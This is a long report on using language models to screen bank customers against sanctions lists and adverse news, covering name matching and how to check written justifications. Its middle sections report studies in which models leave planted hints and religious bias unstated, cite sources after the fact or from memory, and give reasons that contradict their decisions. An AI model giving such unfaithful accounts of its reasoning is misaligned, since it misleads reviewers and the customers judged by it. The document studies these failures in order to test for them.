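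An organisation can also be mistaken for its predecessor. World-Check, a database that banks use to research customers, placed London's Finsbury Park Mosque in its "Terrorism" category. The profile relied on press reports from many years earlier, before the mosque was reorganised and the company that now runs it existed. The company's bank closed its account and several other banks turned it away, which the company attributed to the profile. It first learned of the profile from the BBC in 2015. These details come from the court statement reproduced in Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017).

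Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, apologised and paid £10,000 in damages. IBTimes UK (2017) reported that 25 to 30 other people who believed they were in the database had contacted the mosque's lawyers. Middle East Eye reported that World-Check later removed Majed al-Zeer, the director of the Palestinian Return Centre, from the same category and paid him £10,000. His case appears to have been about the accusation itself rather than mistaken identity.

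A language model can avoid TransUnion's mistake because it can compare ages, places and occupations as well as names. But it can also explain a wrong match persuasively, for example by writing that a fuel trader in a port city could easily have become a shipping director, without mentioning the two people's ages.

### The evidence for a match

OFAC, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions, updated its guidance on possible matches in September 2026. It recommends that firms compare every detail in the list entry with everything they know about the customer. An entry may include former names, aliases, nationality, place and date of birth, addresses, and passport or tax numbers. If a firm knows too little, it may need to ask for a document such as a birth certificate.

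These details differ in how much they prove. Suppose 1,000 other adults share a customer's name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. About 17 of them would be the same age as the customer, and one or two would have been born in the same month and year. The chance that any of them shared his exact date of birth would be about 5%. A matching age is therefore weak evidence that the source describes the customer, though a difference of eight years is strong evidence that it describes someone else.

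A date can also lead to the opposite error, wrongly clearing a listed person, because a small discrepancy may be a typing error. Huyut found that one model made this error mainly because it treated such discrepancies as conflicts.

Identity numbers are stronger evidence than dates, and relatives' names can help when a number is missing. *OpenSanctions Pairs*, a collection of paired records from sanctions lists and similar sources, includes two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They share a country and a sanctions programme, and matching rules scored the pair 0.98 out of 1. But their national identity numbers differ, as do their fathers' names (Muhammad Khan and Haji Muhammad) and their addresses (Lahore and Attock). Without the numbers, a reviewer would find it harder to decide, because people move and lists record names inconsistently.

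Differences in place or occupation need interpretation. OpenSanctions describes two records of a Chinese politician that agreed on name, birth month and ethnicity, but one listed him as a delegate to the National People's Congress for Ningxia and the other for Gansu. Provinces elect their own delegates, so a second model flagged the match as doubtful and a human reviewed it. An ordinary change of address would have been much weaker evidence that the records described different people. Models also report conflicts where there are none. Some had trouble accounting for the possibility that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

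Nationality is similarly ambiguous. OFAC mentions a different nationality as a possible sign of a false match, but the policy in Huyut's test did not let the model clear an alert for that reason alone. The stricter rule is safer because a person can hold two nationalities and a list may record only one.

### What missing fields do to the decision

A missing field is not evidence for or against a match, but a model still needs a way to handle it. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) points out that a sanctions screener may have only a name. OFAC's *Weak Aliases* reproduces the agency's earlier guidance, which told firms that lacked much of the relevant information to get more before comparing again.

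*OpenSanctions Pairs* used a different default. Its standard prompt told models to look for contradictions, treat missing fields as normal, and call two records the same unless they explicitly conflicted. This makes sense for merging duplicate records, where software has already selected pairs with details in common, but it is risky for news articles, which often contain few personal details. If the May 2019 article had not given an age, a model following this prompt would probably have decided that the two Lindqvists were the same man.

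A bank may still want to escalate an alert when it finds no conflict between the customer's details and the article's, because wrongly clearing a customer can have very serious consequences. The justification should then explain that the evidence does not settle who the article is about. Stating that the customer is the accused man would be an accusation based on missing information.

### Tests on pairs of records

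*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. Software selected records with details in common, such as similar names, and analysts at OpenSanctions then judged whether they described the same person, company or other entity. The researchers tested matching rules and language models on samples of these pairs.

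Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of declared matches that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches that the method finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rules had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 99.4%, for an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-4o, the best model, had an F1 of 99.0%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 76.9% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that declared every pair a match would have an F1 of 87.0%.

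A third of the pairs (33.6%) are matches that the software generated automatically. When an analyst merges two records of a politician, the software also merges the attached records of the offices he held, and each merger adds a pair to the collection. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs raise every method's score. Without them, the program that always declares a match would score about 79%.

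For namesakes, a more informative measure is how often a method matches two records that describe different entities. The pairs that match by construction don't affect this rate, because both records in each pair describe the same entity. The table gives approximate rates calculated from published results obtained without the researchers' automatic prompt optimisation.

| Method | Different entities wrongly matched | Same entities wrongly separated |
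| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching rules | 62% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

OpenSanctions set its rules to catch nearly every possible match and left analysts to reject the false ones, so the 62% partly reflects that choice. The models made far fewer false matches, but in avoiding them, Claude Opus 4.5 missed many more true matches. In sanctions screening, that could mean clearing a listed person.

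Even at GPT-4o's error rates, most of the model's matches could be false when true matches are rare. Suppose only 100 of a bank's 10,000 alerts are true matches. At the rates in the table, the model would find about 99 of them and wrongly match about 400 other people, so only one in five of its matches would be correct. The real figure would depend on how difficult the bank's alerts were compared with the pairs in the collection.

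### From records to news stories

Matching a customer to a news story is harder than matching two records. Sanctions records have labelled fields, although the typical record in *OpenSanctions Pairs* has only five filled in. An article has no labels, so the model must first work out which age, town and job belong to which person. If a report on a trial mentions the defendant, a witness and a judge, the model could compare the customer with the wrong person.

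Articles also rarely contain an identity number or a full date of birth, the details that best distinguish people with the same name. The ages they give become outdated, and a reporter may describe the same man as a trader in one story and a company director in the next. But an article may include useful details that a list leaves out, such as a school or a former employer.

No public test appears to measure how often language models match a customer to the wrong person in the news. Banks evidently consider the task difficult. Identity matching in adverse media was one of three subjects at RiskON 2025, which brought researchers together to work on problems in Swiss banking, according to a University of Zurich white paper.

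### Similar names and the same person

Many screening systems begin with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared this method with eight language models. They paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with four alternatives: an identical one, an unrelated one, a variant that should match and a similar one that should not. Each model made 2,756 comparisons. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." should not.

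The four larger models produced 92% fewer false matches on average than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones. The four smaller models produced 80% fewer false matches and found as many true ones as the larger models. Some of the models' advantage came from recognising abbreviations, which simple software can also handle. On the original text, the models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method, but this lead fell to about 17% after the researchers standardised terms such as "Ltd" and "St".

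Fuzzy matching made 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds, while the larger models averaged 0.45 seconds per comparison. At that speed, the larger models would take about 125 hours to make a million comparisons one after another.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose sending only the hard cases to a language model. Their system accepts identical text, then gives other pairs a fuzzy-matching score from 0 to 100. It rejects pairs below 45, accepts pairs above 98 and passes the rest to the model. This reduced the average time by 45%, to 0.25 seconds per comparison, and using the fastest large model halved that time. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but they chose the two limits using results on their own data.

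This shortcut would fail for Lindqvist because his name is identical to the accused man's, so the system would accept the match without consulting a model. The study tested whether two pieces of text were versions of the same name or address, not whether they referred to the same person. A bank could adapt the shortcut to check identity by sending a case to the model or a human when the names agree but other details conflict or are missing.

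The results may not apply to people's names. Allen and Hatfield left them out because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations, which spell names from other languages by their sound. The organisations and addresses came from ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Spain. GPT-4o wrote the close variants, which may be tidier than real errors.

### Names in different scripts

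Smith and colleagues found that language models often missed true matches when one record used the Latin alphabet and the other used Cyrillic or Arabic. Only 3.8% of their pairs combined Latin with another script, so a model could misjudge all of them and still judge 96% of all pairs correctly. A bank with many customers whose names are originally written in other scripts should test those names separately.

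In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of script. They collected 601 pairs of names, with each pair belonging to one person, such as a usual name and a birth name. Each name had an established spelling in both the Latin alphabet and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They asked models whether the two names referred to the same person. They also paired the names of different people with similar careers, such as Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon.

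When the question was in Marathi, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the same-person pairs in Latin script but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 98% of the different-person pairs in both scripts. In a similar test on 374 pairs in Malayalam, a script used in southern India, it recognised only 5.3%.

The model's scores distinguished the pairs better than its answers did. In Malayalam, it scored a same-person pair above a different-person pair 92.5% of the time, but its threshold for answering "yes" was too high. When the researchers added a constant to its scores on 120 of the Devanagari pairs, the share of same-person pairs it recognised rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, while the share of different people it wrongly matched rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. A bank running an open model could make a similar adjustment, but would have to decide how many false matches to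 accept.

Other models can make the opposite error. Gemma-2-2b, an even smaller model, recognised 91.8% of the same-person pairs in Devanagari but correctly rejected only 25.2% of the different-person pairs. A bank using it would get many false matches, including namesakes.

These percentages probably make screening look harder than it is. The models were small and fairly old, they were given no dates of birth, and matching a pseudonym to a birth name can require knowledge beyond spelling. Mixing scripts had less effect than writing both names in Devanagari. With one name in each script, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 29.4% to 35.0% of the pairs, depending on the order, close to its result when both names were in Latin script.

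Using the established Latin spelling of a name helped, but automatically converting the name into the Latin alphabet did not reliably help. A bank should therefore give the model the name in its original script, the spelling in the customer's passport, and any known aliases.

### What the justification should state about identity

The justification should include the claim that the customer is or is not the person in the source, with evidence from both the customer's record and the source. For Lindqvist, the comparison could look like this if the model had received no address or identity number.

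| Detail | Customer's record | Article of May 2019 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Peter Lindqvist | Peter Lindqvist | Match |
| Age in May 2019 | 48, from the date of birth | 39 | Conflict |
| Occupation | Shipping director | Fuel trader | Different, but one person could have held both jobs |
| Place | Not supplied | Malmö | Unknown |
| Identity number | Not supplied | Not given | Unknown |
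| Relatives | Not supplied | Not given | Unknown |

A suitable conclusion would be, "The accused man is at least eight years younger than the customer, and only the name connects them." The bank could reasonably clear the alert if its policy treats such an age gap as enough. A cautious bank could first check the customer's address history for a link to Malmö or look for the accused man's date of birth in court records.

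Software should calculate the ages and fill in that row of the table. Huyut recommends comparing dates with a rule, which does this without error. The model can then handle names, occupations and other details that need interpretation.

The bank also needs a separate comparison for each article. If the 2021 report about the dropped charges gives no age, the model must establish that it concerns the man charged in 2019, for instance by matching the court, the amount or the case number. Otherwise, it could attribute one Peter Lindqvist's dropped charges to another man of the same name.

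## Does the justification give the model's real reasons?

Suppose the bank's model clears the Lindqvist alert and writes that the customer was 48 in May 2019, while the accused man was 39. The ages are correct, the sources support them, and the bank's policy accepts an age gap this large as grounds for clearing. But if the model cleared the alert because the customer has a Swedish name, the justification is unfaithful, because it doesn't give the reason for the decision.

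Most research on whether a model's justification gives its real reasons has used exam questions, encyclopedia articles and synthetic loan applications. Researchers have found that some models choose an answer before writing their reasons, cite sources for claims they would have made without those sources, or make decisions that contradict their stated reasons.

### Reasons written after the decision

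A language model writes its answer word by word, so reasons that come after the decision in a screening form can't have influenced it, although any reasoning the model did beforehand could have. Reasons that come before the decision could have influenced it, but didn't necessarily. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models went on reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. If so, the reasons for easy alerts may be less faithful than those for hard ones.

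In some systems, one model makes the decision and another writes the reasons. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes such a design for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their accounts. One model detects the suspicious accounts, and a language model turns the numerical factors behind each result into an explanation for analysts. The explanation can be faithful only if the language model receives those factors and reports them correctly. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that when language models had to infer which factors mattered in a credit decision, their rankings generally matched the scoring model's poorly. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that a system for writing credit-risk explanations, built as the literature recommends, failed even a minimal faithfulness check.

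When the same model makes a decision and writes the justification, researchers can plant a hint and check whether the model acknowledges using it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the answer in that experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, each of which answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

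DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in the new test, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Two ways of judging acknowledgment gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same answers. The rates therefore depend heavily on the test, and a bank could not apply either study's rate to its own model.

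Where models acknowledged the hint may matter more to a bank. Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer, and users often see only the answer. A keyword search found signs of the hint in the working in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6%. A justification resembles the final answer, so a bank that discards the working may lose the only mention of what influenced the model.

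Models acknowledged hints least often, 35.5% of the time, when the hint was that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A previous reviewer's verdict in a customer's file could have a similar effect, though Young did not test this.

### Factors the model leaves out

Ordinary details can also influence a decision without appearing in the reasons, as planted hints can. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such details in loan approvals, hiring and university admissions. They created two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and compared the decisions. They called an influence unstated if the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

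One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other and wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

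The effect is small, the applications were synthetic and the model dates from 2025. But a reviewer reading either loan decision would have found a real ratio and a reasonable argument about it.

### Citations added after the fact

A model can also produce an answer without relying on a document, then look for one that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to produce it.

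The researchers tested Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, on questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. After the model had answered with citations, they added a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so a citation of the altered document suggested that the model was matching words.

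When the planted phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the researchers had picked the document at random. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The 57% measures how often the model cited the document containing the planted phrase, not the share of all citations that are unfaithful. Some of the relevant documents may have supported the answer in other ways. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding text may change how the model arrives at its answer.

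In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct method. They replaced a date or number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the model again. A model that repeated the original value must have taken it from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

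For one model, the rate was higher when the researchers moved dates further, at 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years compared with 4.6% for changes of two to five. The same model drew 13.2% of its claims from memory when it could produce the value without any passages, but 2.9% when it could not, so the risk is again greatest for well-known people.

Checking whether the source supports a claim does not reliably show whether the model used that source. In the same study, an automatic support check could not distinguish between claims from the model's memory and claims from the passages. This was partly a flaw in the check, because the altered passages contained a different number, which a simple comparison would have revealed. In normal use, however, memory and passage often agree, and comparing the texts then cannot reveal which one the model used.

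van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They ran it with relevant and irrelevant documents and swapped parts of its internal activity between the runs. The decision to add a citation relied heavily on whether the question and the document mentioned the same name, and it could run in parallel with producing the answer. If screening models use the same shortcut, an article about a namesake is exactly the kind of document they would cite.

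### Decisions that contradict the reasons

The case file sometimes shows that a model's decision contradicts its written assessment. Huyut found one model that cleared listed persons even though its assessment called for escalation. The evidence can also contradict the stated reason. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked open models to choose between candidate answers and name what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. The equivalent in screening would be a model that escalates Lindqvist because "the article gives no age" when the article does give one.

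Other contradictions appear only when the model is given a second case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

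### Do the older results still hold?

Command R+ and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are obsolete, and their rates say little about current models. The problem itself persists in newer ones, although their explanations also contain real information. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Five other models tried to predict the decision in the second case, first without and then with the explanation of the first decision. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

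gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11.0% to 36.5%. A 30% reduction would mean, for example, that accuracy rose from 70% to 79%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations reflect something about how it decides.

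However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. The rate was about 6% to 9% for the larger and newer models, with no clear trend by size among commercial models. Abbas and colleagues found that larger models in one family answered from memory more often, but even the largest was small by current standards. A bank shouldn't assume that a newer model gives more faithful reasons.

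### Testing the reasons in the Lindqvist case

Because the text alone can't settle the matter, a bank has to change the evidence and see what happens. The procedure is:

1. Run the original case many times and record how often the model clears it.
2. Make one change, everywhere the fact appears.
3. Run the changed case the same number of times.
4. Compare the decisions, and check whether the reasons changed to fit.

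The table applies this to the justification for clearing Lindqvist, which gave his age as the reason. The assumptions are that the policy allows clearing someone because of an age gap and that the other evidence does not settle his identity.

| Test | Change | What a faithful system should do | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the cited evidence | Delete the age of 39 from the May 2019 article | Report that the accused man's age is unknown and escalate | It still clears the alert or still cites the age |
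| Change a decisive fact | Change the customer's date of birth to 14 March 1980, which makes him 39 in May 2019 | Report that the ages match and escalate | It still clears the alert |
| Change an irrelevant fact | Change the bank branch where he opened his account | Clear the alert for the same reason | The decision or the main reason changes |

The second step is easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of passages but not their titles, so models could still read the original value in the titles. This roughly doubled the rate at which models appeared to answer from memory. In Lindqvist's case, the bank would also have to change the passport data, any age that software had calculated, and any identity number containing the date of birth.

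Repeated runs are necessary because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30, so the original names had evidently misled it.

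If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs in which the model clears the original and changed cases, and n is the number of runs of each, the margin of error for the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 30 runs of each version and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points, so 30 runs can detect a fact that decides the outcome but not a slight preference. To detect the 3.7-point effect of religion, Arcuschin and colleagues compared thousands of different applications. They counted how many decisions changed each way, because random variation should cause about as many changes in one direction as in the other.

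A bank can make a model's output nearly repeatable by setting the model to always choose the most likely next word. With this setting, Rastogi got the same decision in all 1,264 repeats of unchanged cases. A trivial edit may still change a close decision, so the irrelevant change is still needed for comparison.

### What the tests can't show

If changing the customer's date of birth reverses the model's decision, the decision depends on the date of birth. The rest of the justification could still be wrong. The model might also have used the customer's name without saying so, or cited an invented policy section that had no effect on the decision. Each claim about what influenced the decision therefore needs its own test.

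An unchanged decision is also ambiguous, because several reasons may each be enough to produce it. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact rules it out. One model explained the refusal by the assets alone, which was true, but reducing the assets would not have changed the outcome. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar studied, when several reasons applied, correcting just one almost never reversed a refusal.

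The same could happen if the model escalated Lindqvist over the fraud charges. Deleting the May 2019 article might change nothing, because the 2021 article also mentions the charges. The bank would have to remove each article separately and then both together. If the model still described the charges with both articles gone, the information would have to come from somewhere else. Removal scores such as those of Torres and colleagues are therefore harder to interpret, since the remaining evidence may justify the same decision.

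An irrelevant edit can also change a model's choice. Three models switched to the rejected candidate more often when Rastogi supplied the fact they had called missing than after an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A second set of models did not show this effect. In another version of the test, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi put it in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. A bank that compares a decisive change with an irrelevant one should therefore make both in the same document.

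Models may also detect the edit. The largest Qwen model that Abbas and colleagues tested flagged the altered source in about a quarter of cases, giving both the false value and the one it recalled.

Tools that interpret a model's internal activity cannot yet replace these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tried three, and none helped another model predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour.

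### Does a compliance file need the real reasons?

A compliance officer could reply that the model's real reasons don't matter, as long as the file gives reasons that justify the decision and that somebody can check. A human analyst may also recognise a false match at a glance and write up the reasons afterwards, and the bank accepts the file if the reasons are good.

This reply holds when the policy and the facts allow only one decision. If the policy clears anyone whose age differs from the accused person's by eight years or more, and the ages are right, then clearing Lindqvist is correct, and a reviewer could reach the same decision without the model.

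The reply fails when the same facts could justify either decision. Suppose the policy tells reviewers to weigh an age gap against the chance of a newspaper error, and that Peter Lindqvist and Omar Haddad have identical files and news articles except for their names and nationalities. The model could clear Lindqvist, citing the age gap, and escalate Haddad on the grounds that newspapers sometimes get ages wrong. Each justification would pass review, and only someone who compared the two files would see that the name or nationality had made the difference.

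Names can strongly affect how recent models label transactions. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) added deposits to synthetic bank statements, changed only the sender's name, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models selected 15.7% of the deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with names in other languages. For names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, the rate was 92.4%, and writing the same names in Latin letters reduced it to 52.9%. The researchers did not examine the models' reasons, and a name is weak evidence of where money comes from. The test therefore shows that names influence the label, but not that the models conceal this influence.

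Using such information is sometimes appropriate. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that official guidance encourages banks to consider countries and customers' residency status as signs of risk. If the bank's policy treats residence in a high-risk country as a sign of risk, the model may take it into account. The justification should then mention it, so that a reviewer can check that the model used the customer's actual residence rather than inferring it from a name.

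A model's unstated preference can affect every alert in the bank, not just the cases one human analyst handles. But a model is easier to test than an analyst, because it can review two versions of the same file without remembering the first. A bank can take thousands of past alerts where the policy leaves room for judgment, change the names and nationalities while keeping the match between customer and source intact, and count how many decisions change in each direction.

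## How can a justification be checked against its sources?

A reviewer can check the written reasons for a decision with just the case file and a fresh search, whereas finding out what drove the decision takes many runs of the model. The check has eight steps. Software can do the early steps with little effort and almost no errors, which leaves fewer claims for the later steps, where a person or a model has to interpret a text. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on screening justifications. Most of the evidence comes from financial question answering and news summaries.

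### Checks that software can do

The reviewer first splits the justification into claims, because one sentence can be right about a date and wrong about a crime. *FActScore* (2023) made this method popular. It breaks a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, checks every statement against a source, and calculates

score = supported statements / all statements

*OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that this formula gives every statement the same weight. A justification with nine correct statements and one invented conviction would score 90%, so a bank should look at each unsupported statement rather than the score.

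Each claim also has to make sense on its own. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) splits a sentence about a company's revenue and net income into two claims and repeats the company and the quarter in both. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected claims from 14 public test sets and discarded about 42% because a language model judged them ambiguous or impossible to verify alone. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", in which "this" is unclear. Whoever splits the text should also write down any claims it only implies. For example, "The customer was convicted" implies that the customer is the man in the article.

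Next, software looks up every cited document and policy section, because the later checks compare the claim with that text. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that fetches the cited content from the original source instead of relying on the model's account of it. If the verifier can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and returns the reason. The software should also confirm that the search log lists the document, since a model can cite a real article from memory instead of from the search results.

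Software can search the cited document for the exact words of each quotation. A match proves that the document contains those words, but the quotation may still mislead. For example, "defrauding the company" would match an article that says "Lindqvist denied defrauding the company", even though the quotation leaves out the denial. Requiring quotations to be whole sentences reduces this risk.

Ordinary code should compare dates, ages, amounts, list entries and policy numbers, because models are unreliable at this. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report in *FinGround* that general-purpose detectors missed 43% of the errors in calculated financial figures. Their system recalculates such figures from the source tables. Naik and colleagues' anti-money-laundering system compares the amounts, date ranges, jurisdictions and customer identities in a draft with the original case data.

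The code has to check a claim against evidence about the same thing. The verifier in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) counts evidence for or against a claim only if it concerns the same company, period, unit and version of the source. A figure for a different period, for example, neither supports nor refutes the claim. The verifier labels a claim "refuted" only when matching evidence contradicts it, and "unverified" when the evidence can't settle the question.

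A rule that only compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source can reject more supported claims than unsupported ones. When Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker with such a rule in *GauntletScore*, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. Rounding is one likely cause of the wrong rejections, since "about $2 million" is a fair report of $2.4 million in some contexts. A bank could let code reject a claim when two mismatched values both come from labelled fields, and have a person review mismatches found in prose.

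### Checks that need judgment

A claim can pass all these checks and still misreport its source, for example by turning a charge into a conviction. The reviewer therefore asks whether someone who had read only the cited passage would accept the claim. If so, researchers say the passage entails the claim. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, a separate model judges this from the claim and the passage alone, so the writer's arguments can't influence it.

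The passage may support the claim but describe a namesake of the customer. The reviewer therefore compares the customer's details with those in the source, using an identity table like the one shown earlier.

The next step is a new search for anything that would overturn the claim, such as an acquittal, a successful appeal or removal from a sanctions list. This is the step meant to catch omissions, which *FActScore* does not count. A model can even raise its score by writing less.

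Finally, the reviewer applies the bank's policy to the remaining claims. This step has to come last because the earlier checks may have removed the findings the decision was based on.

A justification that passes all eight steps may still be unfaithful, which only tests that change or remove evidence can reveal.

### The Lindqvist justification, claim by claim

The bank's model wrote that the customer "was convicted in 2019 of a 24 million dollar fraud" and that the bank must escalate the case under "policy section 4.2". Even if it cited the May 2019 article for the conviction, checking quotations against their source would not test this justification, because it contains no quotations.

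| Claim | Check | Result | Corrected wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy section 4.2 requires escalation | Look up the section | Fails: no such section | Delete, and cite the policy's actual rule on conflicting ages |
| The fraud amounted to $24 million | Compare the amounts by code | Fails: the article gives $2.4 million | "a $2.4 million invoice fraud" |
| The event took place in 2019 | Compare the dates by code | Passes | "in May 2019" |
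| A court convicted the man | Compare the claim with the passage | Fails: the article reports a charge | "prosecutors charged" |
| The man is the customer (implied) | Compare the personal details | Fails: he was 39 and the customer was 48 | "a 39-year-old Malmö fuel trader of the same name" |
| Nothing has since changed (implied) | Search for later reports | Fails: prosecutors dropped the charges | "and dropped the charges in 2021" |
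| The bank must escalate | Apply the policy to the corrected findings | Fails, if the policy accepts this age gap as grounds for clearing | "Clear the alert" |

The corrected justification would read, "In May 2019 prosecutors charged Peter Lindqvist, a 39-year-old Malmö fuel trader, with a $2.4 million invoice fraud, and in 2021 they dropped the charges. The customer was 48 in May 2019 and matches Lindqvist only in name. The alert should be cleared under the policy's rule on conflicting ages."

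The original justification was so bad that almost any check would have raised doubts about it. One with a single error is harder to catch because it will pass most of the checks.

| Text with one error | Check that catches it |
| --- | --- |
| The right policy rule with the wrong section number | Looking up the section |
| A quotation that rewords the article without changing its meaning | Exact matching |
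| "Prosecutors charged a Peter Lindqvist, 39, with a $24 million fraud" | Comparing amounts |
| "A court convicted a Peter Lindqvist, 39, in 2019" | Entailment |
| "In May 2019 prosecutors charged the customer with a $2.4 million invoice fraud" | Comparing personal details |
| "In May 2019 prosecutors charged a Peter Lindqvist, 39", with no mention of 2021 | Searching for later reports |
| All the corrected findings, followed by "escalate, because the customer is the accused man" | Comparing the decision with the findings |

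The wrong amount might also fail the entailment check, though verifiers often miss wrong numbers. Each of the other errors would fail only one check. A reviewer who only opened the cited article would probably approve the sentence about the customer and the sentence that leaves out 2021.

### How verifiers judge entailment

Entailment is the hardest check to automate, and researchers have built three main kinds of verifier for it.

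An entailment model is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and returns the probability that the passage supports the claim. It learns from examples that people have labelled.

Specialised checkers do the same job but are trained on examples written for fact-checking. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write examples with realistic errors, including some that a reader can detect only by combining several sentences. A small model trained on these examples was as accurate as GPT-4 and cost 400 times less to run. *MiniCheck* also combined existing test sets into a larger one, LLM-AggreFact, which has a public leaderboard. The top five places are now held by decision models, which several companies released in 2026 and which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text.

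A general language model can also act as the judge, if the prompt contains the passage, the claim and instructions. Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to such a prompt, which improved the performance of 11 of the 12 models they tested.

Hobbs and Hinson combined two fast decision models with a slower general model and tested the combined system on all 29,320 claims in LLM-AggreFact. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Their system scored 79.5%, level with the best single model, nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they fixed its design before the test and published every verdict.

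The next table compares the system with its three component models on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

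The verifiers differ more in the kinds of errors they make than in their overall scores. A bank most concerned about invented accusations would prefer the general model, while one short of reviewers might choose a decision model, which raises fewer false alarms.

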